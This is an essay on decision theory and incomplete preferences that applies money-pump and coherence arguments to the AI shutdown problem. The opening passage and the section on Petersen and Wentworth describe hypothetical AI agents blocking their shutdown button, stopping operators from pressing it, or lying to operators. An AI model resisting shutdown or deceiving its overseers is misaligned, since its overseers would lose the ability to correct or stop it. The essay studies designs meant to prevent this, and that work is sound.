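An agent that maximized its expected total would block the button, since 1.8 is more than 1.2. But Timestep Dominance requires an agent to prefer one option to another whenever it gives at least as high an expected total for every possible time of shutdown and a higher one for at least one of those times. Leaving the button alone gives a higher total for each possible time, so the agent must prefer to leave it. The defense therefore works only if not resisting shutdown always meets this condition. One reader replied that an agent might have idle computing time, or might need fewer resources to lie to its operators than to gather true information. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce a system's performance.

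### Does the agent complete its preferences at the start?

Wentworth did not accept Petersen's account of trammelling. He thought that an agent following DSM picks one of its permissible plans at the outset and then behaves as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. We can't know in advance which ranking it will be, but he thought the agent had completed its preferences all the same. In his view, DSM merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment. An agent might first settle on a plan in which nobody presses its button, and then stop its operators from pressing it.

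Petersen replied that a single path doesn't reveal a ranking. A woman offered the cello, the cello with $10, or the boat might pick the boat once and the cello with $10 the next time. Petersen later gave an example in which the woman chooses first between the boat with $10 and the cello, then between the cello with $10 and the boat, and keeps both items.

| First pick | Second pick | Does DSM permit the result? |
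|---|---|---|
| Cello | Cello with $10 | Yes |
| Cello | Boat | No |
| Boat with $10 | Cello with $10 | Yes |
| Boat with $10 | Boat | Yes |

DSM rules out ending up with both the cello and the boat, because she could have had both with $10 added to each. No complete ranking permits exactly the other three results. It would have to rank the cello equal to the boat with $10, and the cello with $10 equal to the boat. It would then have to rank the boat with $10 both above and below the boat alone.

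Suppose an agent has finitely many utility functions and finitely many plans, and can also choose among its plans at random. By the same geometry as in the Complete Class Theorem, every plan that DSM permits at the start maximizes some weighted sum of those functions. So Wentworth is right that, in such cases, we can describe whatever the agent does as maximizing one utility function. But different permissible plans may require different weights, so Petersen is also right that no single ranking need fit them all. A ranking that fits what the agent did in one problem therefore may not predict what it will do in the next, separate one.

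Wentworth then restated his concern in terms of revealed preferences, those inferred from what an agent pays for. To be safe, an agent should refuse to spend anything on getting its button pressed or unpressed, but to be useful, it should spend resources on better results in each case. An agent that did both across a wide enough range of results would reveal a gap, which no ordinary utility maximizer has. Wentworth asked whether a capable agent following DSM in a realistic environment would keep revealing this gap. He thought that if it would, the main obstacle to solving the shutdown problem would be gone.

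Petersen agreed that an agent that was both useful and willing to shut down would reveal a gap in its preferences, but noted that most behavior reveals much less. Someone who takes the cello instead of the boat may prefer it, be indifferent or have a gap, and if she is choosing between gambles, her choice also depends on her beliefs. The theorems' test for a gap is whether a choice remains arbitrary, and an agent can pass that test even if it would give something up to influence its shutdown button.

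Another reader described a case in which this difference matters. Let A and A+ be outcomes in which the button is not pressed, with A+ better than A, and let B be an outcome in which it is pressed. An agent can take A now, or move to B and from there to A+. DSM requires it to give up A because A+ is available, so it takes a step that leads to the button being pressed. Petersen replied that the agent may end up with either A+ or B, so it has no reason to make one more likely than the other. That is true, but the agent has still moved between options it does not rank to avoid a loss, which was the purpose of John and David's contract.

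DSM therefore doesn't ensure that an agent leaves its button alone, and Petersen never said it did. Thornley's other conditions have to provide that guarantee. Wentworth later said he was reasonably optimistic about overcoming these problems, but that a different decision rule wouldn't automatically be enough. At the time of their exchange, Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that followed both DSM and all of Thornley's conditions would behave.

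## The case that every policy maximizes some utility function

Petersen and Wentworth disagreed about whether an agent with gaps in its preferences ends up ranking things like cellos and boats. If a utility function can score whole histories rather than individual things, some utility function will fit any agent's behavior, whether or not the agent avoids money pumps. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this to argue that we learn nothing about how an AI system will behave by calling it an expected utility maximizer.

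### The construction

A policy specifies what an agent will do after every possible history. For any policy that always picks a definite action, Shah defines a utility function U over a history h and the next action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum of these scores over all its steps. We can prove that the policy maximizes this total:

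1. No action scores more than 1, so no policy can total more than T over T steps.
2. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, however the world responds, so it totals T.
3. Its expected total is therefore T whatever the probabilities of different events, and no other policy can do better.

The proof assumes a fixed number of steps. Without that assumption, an agent might gain by departing from the policy to last longer. Suppose the policy has the agent switch itself off at the third step, for a total of 3. An agent that refused once and then followed the policy for ten more steps would total 12. We can fix this by giving 0 for every step from the first departure onward, so the agent that refuses totals only 2.

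Policies that choose at random need a different function. If U has the same value for every history and action, all policies tie, so even tossing a coin at every step is optimal. But under any utility function, a coin toss between two actions has the average of their expected utilities, so it can't be better than both. The coin toss is therefore optimal only if the two actions have equal expected utility.

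### A robot that twitches and a professor who loses $75

Shah's main example is a robot that constantly twitches, perhaps because a random number generator drives its motors. It has no plans and protects nothing, but it maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the exact twitches it makes and 0 to anything else. By contrast, a capable robot trying to twitch as much as possible might guard its power supply so that it could keep twitching. If Shah's robot breaks down, we can just as easily write a function that gives the top score to breaking down at that moment.

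The construction also fits an agent that gets money-pumped. The myopic Mr. S. pays $25 three times and ends up with his original post. His policy is to accept each offer, so he scores 3 out of 3. If he had refused the last offer, he would have kept $25 but scored only 2. The woman who pays $10 for her own cello also gets a perfect score, as does the woman who follows the memory rule and keeps her money. So being unexploitable can't be what makes an agent a maximizer in this sense.

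Shah was criticizing the argument that advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies, therefore maximize expected utility, and therefore pursue goals in dangerous ways, such as by gathering resources. If every policy maximizes some utility function, harmless systems do too, so the fact that a system maximizes expected utility can't show that it is dangerous. Shah also points out that in a world without chance, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and it would be strange if that were enough to make a system dangerous.

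He does expect a system that explicitly represents its utility function to pursue goals in most cases, because the function would have to be fairly simple. He also thinks people are likely to build systems that pursue goals. But these are claims about engineering and what people want, and no coherence theorem establishes them.

### Why Thornley and Shah can both be right

Shah's result is compatible with Thornley's claim in *There are no coherence theorems* that we can't represent an agent with incomplete preferences as maximizing expected utility. Thornley means a function that scores outcomes and matches all the agent's preferences, while Shah's function scores each action given the history before it and only has to match what the agent does.

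Suppose the woman makes three separate choices. On Monday she takes a free boat over a free cello. On Tuesday she pays $10 for a cello rather than take a free boat. On Wednesday she takes a free cello rather than pay $10 for one. Her preferences permit the first two choices and require the third.

| What the function scores | It must match her preferences, including her gaps | It must only make her three choices optimal |
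|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | Impossible | Possible only if all three outcomes score the same |
| Histories and actions | Impossible if she also has such gaps between histories | Always possible |

Thornley's claim concerns the top left cell, where the three-line proof about the cello, the boat and the extra $10 applies. In the top right cell, a utility function must score the boat at least as high as the cello, the cello at least as high as the cello less $10, and the cello less $10 at least as high as the boat. It must therefore score all three equally, which means that throwing away $10 would also be optimal for her.

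Describing the options in more detail doesn't by itself make her able to compare them. If she can't compare a history that ends with the cello to one that ends with the boat, and still can't when $10 is added to the first, the three-line proof applies to histories as it does to goods. Shah's claim concerns the bottom right cell. His function assigns 1 to "take the boat on Monday" and 0 to "take the cello on Monday", which only records what she took.

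### Limiting what counts as an outcome

Several people have objected that nobody who appeals to money pumps has functions like Shah's in mind. Wentworth argued that coherence theorems assume some resource, such as money or energy, that the agent would rather have more of. An agent is wasteful if it could have reached the same result using less of that resource. On this reading, the theorems might yield real predictions about a bacterium searching for food with limited energy. Shah agreed that the theorems have content once we specify the resources. He had objected only to drawing conclusions from a system's intelligence alone.

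Another proposal is to treat two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents, such as training or natural selection, would select for one over the other. Such a process is unlikely to select for one random order of a robot's twitches over another, so a utility function couldn't score one exact order higher. This rules out Shah's construction for the robot, although a utility function that gives every outcome the same score still fits the robot's behavior.

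If we limit what counts as an outcome, the claim that unexploitable agents maximize a utility function has some content, but the woman with the memory rule is a counterexample. Nobody can take her $10, and no score for final outcomes fits her choices. If we count "the boat after turning down the cello" as a separate outcome, we can find a score that fits her choices, but we can find one for Mr. S. in the same way.

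Yudkowsky has replied to Shah that training that grades an AI system on its results would penalize strategies that run in circles, and so would eliminate any overriding preference for circular trades. One reader answered that this adds the premise that training makes the system care about outcomes, and that this premise needs its own defense. The reader imagined a class of teenagers running a play stock market who don't care about the fake money and only want the prices to match their favorite funny numbers. The market would be full of easy profits, but the teenagers wouldn't mind missing them.

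Another reader replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money and leave the market to people who trade consistently. That is a good reason to expect few circular traders where agents compete for money. But it doesn't favor complete preferences over incomplete ones combined with the memory rule, since a trader who follows that rule doesn't pay for what she could have kept for free.

### Ngo's doubts about coherent behavior

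Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, largely agrees with Shah and doubts that we can usefully call behavior coherent or incoherent. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern preferences at a single moment between lotteries with known probabilities, whereas behavior takes place over time and the agent often doesn't know the probabilities. To extend the axioms to behavior, we have to decide whether the agent ranks states (snapshots of the world at one time) or trajectories (complete courses of events).

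Suppose a traveler pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. He seems to have wasted $150 if he is ranking states, but he may instead be ranking trajectories and like round trips.

Ngo thinks that defining utility over states of the world leaves out too much. For example, an author might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world could show whether she had succeeded, because records may be lost or false. Defining utility over trajectories allows too much, since whatever an agent does, we can say that it liked the resulting trajectory best.

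Even if we require preferences to be over states, it is hard to show that an agent is incoherent. An agent that is indifferent between all states may do anything. If we don't know what an agent believes, we can explain almost any action by attributing some bizarre belief to it. And the traveler who returns to San Francisco is never in exactly the same state as before, because he is older and remembers the trip.

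One reader replied that exact indifference is rare. If we drew an agent's rewards at random from a continuous range, the chance that two trajectories tie for best would be zero. This makes universal indifference an unlikely explanation of behavior, but the reply doesn't address explanations that rely on strange beliefs or on states that never recur.

Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and talk about goal-directedness instead, while admitting that this is a matter of judgment. That seems right when we know nothing about what an agent cares about, but we often know something. The department head can reasonably assume that Mr. S. cares about rank and money and not about how many offers he has accepted. If so, Mr. S. has lost $75 and gained nothing he cares about, even though time has passed. Whether we can call him incoherent then depends on what we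 know about him as well as on the mathematics.

### Asking what the agent would have done

Wentworth also argued that Shah's point is weaker if we know what an agent would do in other circumstances, and Shah agreed that the hypothesis of utility maximization is then no longer empty. But learning what the robot would have done after a different history doesn't help, because Shah's construction already covers a whole policy. We only have to assign a utility of 1 to that action too.

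It helps to keep the list of things the agent is ranking fixed and vary the choices. Suppose we describe to the woman the three possible histories in the Single-Souring Money Pump: keeping the cello, stopping at the boat, and buying the cello back for $10. We then ask her many times which of two histories she would choose. She always picks keeping the cello over buying it back, but when stopping at the boat is one of the two, she sometimes picks it and sometimes doesn't. The same three-line proof shows that no function that scores only these three histories fits her answers.

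The hypothesis that she maximizes a function of these histories has therefore failed a test. We could keep the hypothesis by counting each question as part of a longer history, but then no answer could count against it. As Shah pointed out, someone who knows only that a future AI system will be intelligent has no such answers to work with.

### Whether utility is the best way to predict an agent

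Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's proof but thinks we should ask whether treating a system as a maximizer is the best way to predict it. Most people can predict a chess program better by looking for the winning move than by working through its code. With the twitching robot, they do better to assume that it will twitch again than to treat it as a maximizer. Shah's function doesn't help, because we can't write it down until we know what the robot will do. Fernandez compares using it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and did it.

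On this view, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximizer. Fernandez expects most such systems to seek computing power and try to survive, because we would predict them by imagining what we would do with the same goal.

Shah replied that this test partly measures the observer's ignorance. Many people with no technical training can best predict what their laptops will do by imagining that the machines want something, but they have no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. Another reader pointed out that, to find out whether a system is best modeled as a maximizer, we may have to work out so much of its behavior that we could check directly whether it is dangerous.

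Fernandez's test still explains why Shah's function seems unhelpful when we apply it to the woman. If we know her preferences and her memory rule, we can already predict that she won't buy back her cello. Turning the rule into a score for histories doesn't improve that prediction.

### Pressure toward coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) objects that Shah treats a question about probability as one about logic. Coherence may be compatible with every kind of behavior and still make some kinds more likely.

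Grace also argues that an agent can look coherent from the outside without being coherent. She imagines two couples in parked cars, one happy to sit there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. Similarly, a twitching creature may have preferences that its twitching doesn't serve. If it can notice this and change itself, its behavior will change, even though some utility function already fitted its twitching.

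Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. We could say that the program likes this exact sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two. Its makers would have a similar reason to fix it, and it might lose out to more consistent competitors.

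Grace guesses that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that stops working against itself wastes less effort, and it is more likely to end up with a more consistent version of its old goals than with a new desire to perform a particular series of twitches. She doesn't claim that the pressure is strong, and notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists conditions for the pressure to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the problem, expect losses large enough to matter, respond by becoming more coherent, and be able to change its own preferences.

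The third condition fails for an agent that values whole histories. Grace describes someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, and the airline hasn't money-pumped this traveler, who wanted the trip. A person who values going around in a circle for its own sake also loses nothing in a cycle and has no reason to change. Grace accepts this for a creature that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. Her argument therefore needs a premise about what agents value, and she thinks AI systems are more likely to start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks.

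Even with that premise, pressure to stop losing things need not push an agent to complete its preferences. Grace describes a creature that doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, and she expects it to settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. She calls the creature indifferent, but since a small change in price doesn't give it a preference, it has a preferential gap. It could lose five blue balls by buying a red ball for fifteen and selling it for ten. A fixed rate would prevent this, but so would remembering the fifteen blue balls it gave up. Which solution it adopts depends on how easily it can remember its trades and how it responds to losses.

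### Unexploitable agents that follow rules

An essay from May 2026 uses utilities over actions to argue that an AI system can be unexploitable without trying to control the world. Suppose we have a trading system whose only goal is profit, and we build a second system that copies the first whenever it would do something legal and makes no trade whenever it would do something illegal. If the second system's utility function assigns 1 to following this rule and 0 to anything else, the system maximizes expected utility, and breaking the law to earn more would lower its score.

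The same approach allows rules about the past, such as never being the first to cheat a partner. The essay also mentions chess programs, which play far better than any human but consider only legal moves. They don't hack the game or insult their opponents, even if that might help them win.

This refutes the claim that every utility maximizer will ignore rules and seize whatever it can. But a trading system can score perfectly and still lose its owner's money. Suppose the profit-seeking system would buy shares for $100, planning to sell them illegally for $110. The copy also buys the shares, because that step is legal, but then refuses to make the illegal sale. If the shares fall to $90, the copy has lost $10 and still scored 1 at every step.

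A better design would compare complete plans and choose the most profitable legal one. It would also have a utility function over histories, but it would foresee that it couldn't make the illegal sale and would buy the shares only if they were worth having without that sale. It would deliberately give up only the profits that required breaking the law.

Whether anyone will build such systems is a practical question, and the essay mainly advises arguing about it directly instead of appealing to decision theory. Training a system to obey the law is harder than training it to make money, because a trading system's profits are visible every day, while courts may take much longer to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could train a profit-seeking system first and then train another to imitate it within the rules. That would require two training runs, and it would fail if the first system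 could do serious harm before anyone could copy it. The essay predicts that AI companies will want rule-following systems for ordinary commercial work, but warns that a company racing to build superintelligence might decide that the extra safety isn't worth it.

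## Whether the protective rule is itself a preference

Thornley holds that the memory rule protects the woman's money without filling the gap in her preferences. One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* doubted this. Once the woman has turned down the cello, she will always choose the boat over the cello less $10, and the reader saw no difference between deciding to do that and coming to prefer the boat. If the reader is right, she has had to fill the gap to avoid the money pump.

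Thornley answered that this depends on what a preference is. If preferring X to Y just means reliably choosing X over Y, then adopting the policy is forming a preference. But we could also require, for example, that an agent choosing between lotteries take opportunities to make X more likely and Y less likely. An agent can follow the policy without doing that.

### The same choice with lotteries

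Suppose two utility functions represent the woman's preferences. Both count money in dollars and give the cello a score of 0, but the first gives the boat 100 and the second gives it −100. She has turned down the cello, and the dealer now offers her gambles, at various odds, between the boat and the cello less $10.

| What she could choose now | First function | Second function | Does the memory rule allow it? |
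|---|---|---|---|
| The boat for certain | 100 | −100 | Yes |
| 90% boat, 10% cello less $10 | 89 | −91 | Yes |
| 10% boat, 90% cello less $10 | 1 | −19 | Yes |
| 5% boat, 95% cello less $10 | −4.5 | −14.5 | No |
| The cello less $10 for certain | −10 | −10 | No |

The rule forbids only what she likes less than the cello, meaning anything that scores below 0 on both functions. If she has to choose between the second and third rows, she may take either. Someone who preferred the boat to the cello less $10 would always take the 90 percent chance of the boat. So the woman's rule and that preference lead to different behavior, although they lead to the same choice when both options are certain.

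Another reader thought this left her open to a money pump with lotteries, because she might take the third row and then have a 90 percent chance of paying $10 for her own cello. But she would also have a 10 percent chance of the boat, which on the first function barely makes up for the risk, so by her own preferences she has not chosen anything worse than the cello. If the chance of the boat fell below one in eleven, it would no longer make up for the risk on either function, and the rule would stop her.

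Thornley also thought that timing mattered, even if we accept the simpler definition of a preference. To avoid money pumps, an agent might have to complete all its preferences before it starts trading, or it might only have to settle a comparison once it has met offers arranged like a money pump. In the second case, an agent that rarely met such offers would keep most of the gaps in its preferences.

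### Dispositions to choose and mental rankings

The reader's objection relies on the economists' view that preferences are dispositions to choose, whatever is going on in the agent's head. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson instead treats a preference as a disposition to mentally rank two options when comparing them. A person has a gap between cellos and boats if, on comparing them, she would not rank either at least as high as the other. She doesn't have a gap merely because she has never thought about them.

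The two views give different accounts of the memory rule. Someone who looks only at choices will find that the woman reliably takes the boat over the cello less $10 when she has turned down the cello, and takes either when she hasn't. He can say that her preference changes with her past, or that it never changes because her preferences are between histories. On the mental view, whether she prefers the boat after turning down the cello depends on how she ranks the two options in her mind. If she still ranks neither above the other, and takes the boat only because of her rule, she still has the gap.

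The dispositional and mental views of preference also disagree about people who refuse trades. Take a woman who has either a cello or a boat and always keeps the one she has. If preferences are dispositions to choose between goods, swapping the two while she is asleep reverses her preference. On the mental view, the swap doesn't change her preferences. She has a preferential gap between the cello and the boat, and a habit of keeping what she has.

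The mental view describes both women more simply, but it makes gaps harder to detect. Another woman might form a real preference for the boat each time she turned down a cello, and lose it after the deal. If nobody offered her lotteries, she would behave just like the woman with the rule.

Gustafsson can accept either account of the rule. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the defence that the woman leaves a comparison open until she has to make it and then forms a preference, because this confuses having a gap with not having compared the options yet. If she has compared them, Gustafsson's earlier objections apply, namely that a gap she must revise is irrational and that her rule lets a sunk cost guide her. Thornley has less freedom, because he can say that she avoids the loss and keeps her gap only if he adopts the mental view or a choice-based view that includes lotteries.

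### One rule in two decision trees

We can ask whether she has a utility function, whichever view of preference we take. Let A be the cello, B the boat and A- the cello minus $10. In the first tree, she can take A now or go on to choose between B and A-. In the second, she can only choose between B and A-.

| | Tree 1: A now, or B or A- later | Tree 2: B or A- |
|---|---|---|
| Endings her rule permits | A and B | B and A- |
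| What a utility function over endings would need | u(A) = u(B) > u(A-) | u(B) = u(A-) |
| Scores that depend on the tree | A = 1, B = 1, A- = 0 | B = 1, A- = 1 |

No utility function that depends only on the final outcome fits the choices in both trees, because B would need a higher utility than A- in the first tree and the same utility as A- in the second.

The last row uses a function that also takes the tree into account:

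U(x, T) = 1 if tree T offers nothing she prefers to x, and 0 otherwise.

U fits her choices in both trees and, unlike Shah's construction, is not empty. Shah's construction could give a perfect score to the woman who pays $10 for her own cello, but U gives her 0. U can also conflict with the memory rule. In the single-sweetening pump, U gives the plain cello 0, while the memory rule without foresight lets her take it.

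Still, U seems only to restate what she does. We can't calculate it without a list of her preferences, including her gaps. Once we have the list, we don't need the numbers, because we can explain her choices in both trees by saying that she accepts any ending on offer unless she prefers another. The numbers also mean very little from one tree to the next. We could score both endings in the second tree at 57 and predict the same choices. And saying that an agent maximizes U only means that it avoids dominated endings.

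U also stops working as a utility function when we add chance. Suppose the woman can have the cello less $10 for certain, or a gamble with a 1 percent chance of the cello and a 99 percent chance of nothing. She prefers the cello to both of the other endings, so they score 0. The gamble then has an expected score of 0.01, while paying the $10 scores 0. To maximize expected U, she would have to accept a 99 percent chance of losing the cello to save $10, and she would surely refuse. We could avoid this by scoring whole gambles instead of endings, but then we would no longer be averaging the utilities of outcomes, so the result would not be expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

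### Broome's rule for counting outcomes

U fits both trees because it scores A- as two different things, depending on whether A was available. We could instead split the boat, giving 1 to the cello and to "the boat after turning down the cello", and 0 to the cello less $10 and to a boat that came with no earlier offer. These scores also fit both trees. So whether she maximizes a utility function over outcomes here depends on whether "the boat after turning down the cello" is a different outcome from the boat.

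Philosophers have debated this question using other examples. The economist Amartya Sen described a polite guest who never takes the largest piece of cake. She takes the medium piece when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small piece when offered only the small and the medium. No ranking of the pieces explains both choices. Her choices become consistent if we redescribe the medium piece as "the second largest" in the first case and "the largest" in the second.

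Broome worried that unlimited redescription of options would leave transitivity with nothing to rule out. His example is Maurice, who chooses between Rome, mountaineering and home. Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. If we may always include the alternative in the description of an option, then "home when the alternative is Rome" appears in only one choice. It can never be compared with mountaineering, because the alternative would then be mountaineering. Transitivity relates a person's choices to one another, so if no option appears in more than one choice, nobody can violate it.

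In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues against the moderate Humean, who follows David Hume in thinking that people may prefer anything to anything as long as their preferences are consistent. He concludes that such a person must end up allowing every pattern of actual choice.

Broome offered two ways to avoid this. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could count them as different whenever we like, but hold that rationality requires people to be indifferent between some of them. Both imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean can't accept. Susan Hurley had reached a related view in *Natural Reasons* (1989), arguing that consistency can't constrain people's preferences without substantive limits on what they can intelligibly care about.

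To apply Broome's rule to the woman, we must ask whether having turned down a cello could make it rational to prefer one boat to another just like it. It is hard to think of a reason, since turning down the cello doesn't change the boat. It is easier to find a reason for treating the cello less $10 as two different outcomes, because she might feel foolish if she paid for a cello she could have kept. But she can follow the memory rule without feeling foolish. Broome's rule then seems to count the boat as a single outcome and the cello less $10 as another, so that no utility function fits both trees.

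Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out that "rational" can mean two things in Broome's rule. It may mean only that the new preference makes the person's choices coherent. In that case the rule would allow "the boat after turning down the cello", but it would also allow almost any other description we invented to make the choices coherent. Or it may mean that the preference is justified, and then we first have to settle whether people may care about offers they have passed up. Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about nearly the same question, so the rule can't decide between them.

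### Gustafsson's amendment

*Money-Pump Arguments* objects to Broome's rule for a reason that matters especially when preferences are incomplete. Suppose two things are so different that rationality requires a gap between them. Nobody could then rationally prefer one to the other, so Broome's rule would count them as the same outcome, even if they were the cello and the boat. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them.

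Gustafsson's test allows Maurice to care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that mountaineering was the alternative. "Staying at home without being a coward" is therefore a proper outcome, and someone could in principle offer Maurice a choice between it and mountaineering. He can then be money-pumped if his preferences among the proper outcomes contain a cycle.

If the woman avoids buying back her cello because it would embarrass her, the embarrassment is part of the outcome, and she should also avoid it when she has refused no offers. She might refuse a cello at $10 less if her friends would wrongly believe she had just given it away. If she wouldn't mind that, and cares only about which offers she has refused, Gustafsson regards the boat as the same outcome in both trees. But this relies on his view that refused offers are sunk costs, which a defender of the memory rule rejects.

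### Asking the agent

James Dreier thought that Broome's rule was too strict in one way and too lenient in another. In his view, Maurice may care about whatever he likes, but he must actually have the preference that would make sense of his choices. It isn't enough that we can think of one. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers hiking to staying at home because of how the two are related. If Maurice had never noticed the pattern in his choices, or had noticed it and didn't care, his preferences would be irrational.

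Mamou objects that the evidence Dreier looks for can mislead. According to Mamou, Dreier would accept Maurice's explanation if Maurice preferred "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. Mamou imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices, but because going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She would rather ski than stay at home in any case, so she fails this test, although her choices make as much sense as his. We could also test her other comparisons, but she would then have to rank a great many situations that could never arise.

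Baccelli and Mongin still think Dreier's approach is the best available and works in simple cases. They add that a person may recognize a distinction without caring about it. For example, a guest can know which piece of cake it is polite to take and take the largest anyway.

Dreier would ask whether the woman cares if she turned down a cello before she got her boat. She might well say that it is the same boat either way and that she only wants to avoid paying for nothing. Dreier would then have no ground for counting getting the boat after turning down a cello as a separate outcome, and we should say that she has a gap in her preferences and a protective rule. If she sincerely said that she valued the boat more for having passed up a cello, she would have a preference about histories, and a utility function could represent it.

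Only her answer could settle this, because she can never face a choice between "the boat after turning down the cello" and "the boat when nobody offered a cello". Any decision tree that contains the first outcome also contains an offer of a cello, which rules out the second. The rule looked most like a preference on the view that preferences are only dispositions to choose. But if that view is right, Dreier's question isn't about anything, and we cannot say whether she prefers one of these boats to the other.

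Philip Pettit held that people want things because of their properties. Going to the cinema may attract John because of the film and put him off because it will disappoint his mother. On this approach, two outcomes differ if one has a property that the agent wants or dislikes and the other lacks it. The woman's boat has the same desirable properties in both trees. The cello less $10 may have different ones, because it involves wasting money only in the first tree, and some people dislike waste apart from what it costs them. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate test, because the properties a person wants are usually her reasons for the preferences that Dreier asks about.

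### Doing without a test

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all restrictions of this kind. Suppose someone ought to be indifferent between two outcomes but prefers one and pays to get it. Under Broome's or Gustafsson's rule, her utility function must assign both outcomes the same utility, so she seems to act against her own utilities when she pays. Schwarz says she does what she should, given what she wants, and only her desire is irrational.

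Schwarz thinks much of the dispute is verbal. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they define utility over goods. Many philosophers use "utility" for everything an agent ultimately cares about. In the philosophers' sense, any behavior can fit the theory, because we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way.

This seems right about what utility functions can represent, but it doesn't show that the woman has such a goal. An agent that cared only about ending up with something undominated would maximize U and take the 1 percent gamble on the cello. The woman cares about cellos, boats and money. Her utility function in Schwarz's sense has to represent those concerns, and they still leave a gap between the cello and the boat.

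Redescribing the options also helps her less than it helps the polite guest. Sen's guest takes the medium piece when there are three but rejects it when only the two smaller ones are left. This violates what Sen calls the contraction property, which requires that an option someone would choose from a large set remain acceptable in a smaller one. Baccelli and Mongin object that redescribing the pieces saves this property only trivially, since the two sets then have no pieces in common. The woman never violates it. Any option she would accept from the full set of the cello, the boat and the cello less $10, she would also accept from any pair that includes it. She violates only a further condition, which every complete ranking satisfies: if two options are both acceptable as a pair, adding a third can't rule out just one of them. She would accept either the boat or the cello less $10 when they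 are the only options, but adding the cello rules out only the cello less $10.

Baccelli and Mongin discuss another way to describe such people, which the economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura developed for choices that follow a social norm. In this model, the norm forbids some of the options in each set, and the person chooses among the rest. We can describe the memory rule the same way. In the first tree it forbids the cello less $10 once she has turned down the cello, and in the second it forbids nothing. The boat is then the same option in both trees, and the rule limits her choices without being one of the things she ranks. Just as a guest can stop being polite, she could give up the rule without changing her mind about cellos or boats.

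## What each reading predicts

An observer who only wants to predict the woman's choices needs to know which choices a claim about her excludes, and can leave open whether her rule is a norm or a preference.

### Twenty-four ways to choose

Let A be the cello, A+ the cello with $10 and B the boat. These options form three menus of two and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways for an agent to choose one item from every menu. Suppose we know that the agent prefers A+ to A.

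If the agent has a strict ranking, the boat must come first, second or third. That position determines all four choices, so only 3 of the 24 patterns fit a strict ranking.

Ties add two rankings. If the boat ties with A, the agent can choose either of them when A+ is absent, but its other choices are fixed, and strict rankings already allow both resulting patterns. If the boat ties with A+, the agent always takes the boat over A, but it can take either the boat or A+ when offered only those two, and either one again when offered all three options. That allows four patterns, two of them new, so complete rankings with ties allow five patterns.

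If the agent has a gap between the boat and each version of the cello, it only has to avoid A whenever A+ is on offer. That leaves three choices open, each with two possible answers, so there are eight possible patterns of choice.

| From A and B | From A+ and B | From all three | What allows this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | A+ | Strict ranking, boat last |
| B | A+ | A+ | Strict ranking, boat second |
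| B | B | B | Strict ranking, boat first |
| B | A+ | B | Tie between the boat and A+ |
| B | B | A+ | Tie between the boat and A+ |
| A | A+ | B | Only a gap |
| A | B | A+ | Only a gap |
| A | B | B | Only a gap |

In the last two patterns, the agent's choices form a cycle. It chooses the cello over the boat, the boat over the cello with $10, and the cello with $10 over the cello. Mr. S.'s choices also formed a cycle, but he preferred what he chose at every step. In the remaining pattern that only a gap allows, the agent chooses each version of the cello over the boat when offered just those two options, but chooses the boat when offered all three.

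A utility function over histories allows all 24 patterns, because it can score "A from a menu of A and B" differently from "A from a menu of all three". It even allows the 12 patterns in which the agent takes the plain cello over the cello with $10.

Every pattern of choices that fits a complete ranking also fits a gap, so a single round can refute only the ranking. If an agent with a gap tosses a fair coin at each open choice, it has a 3/8 chance per round of producing a pattern that only a gap allows, and about a 90 percent chance of doing so within five rounds. If it takes the boat every time out of habit, we will never detect the gap from its choices.

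People also make mistakes, and mistakes can look like gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the model of imperfect choice that is most common in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are only more likely to be chosen:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · EU(c))

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. Suppose β is 1, the cello and the boat have equal utility, and $10 adds 0.1. The agent then takes the cello with $10 over the boat 52.5 percent of the time, and we would need about 1,600 choices for that rate to be two standard errors above 50 percent. But the agent would also take the plain cello over the cello with $10 47.5 percent of the time, which the woman never does. The A and A+ menu therefore distinguishes her from this kind of noisy chooser, but not from one who makes more mistakes when the options are very different in kind.

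### How economists test for a utility function

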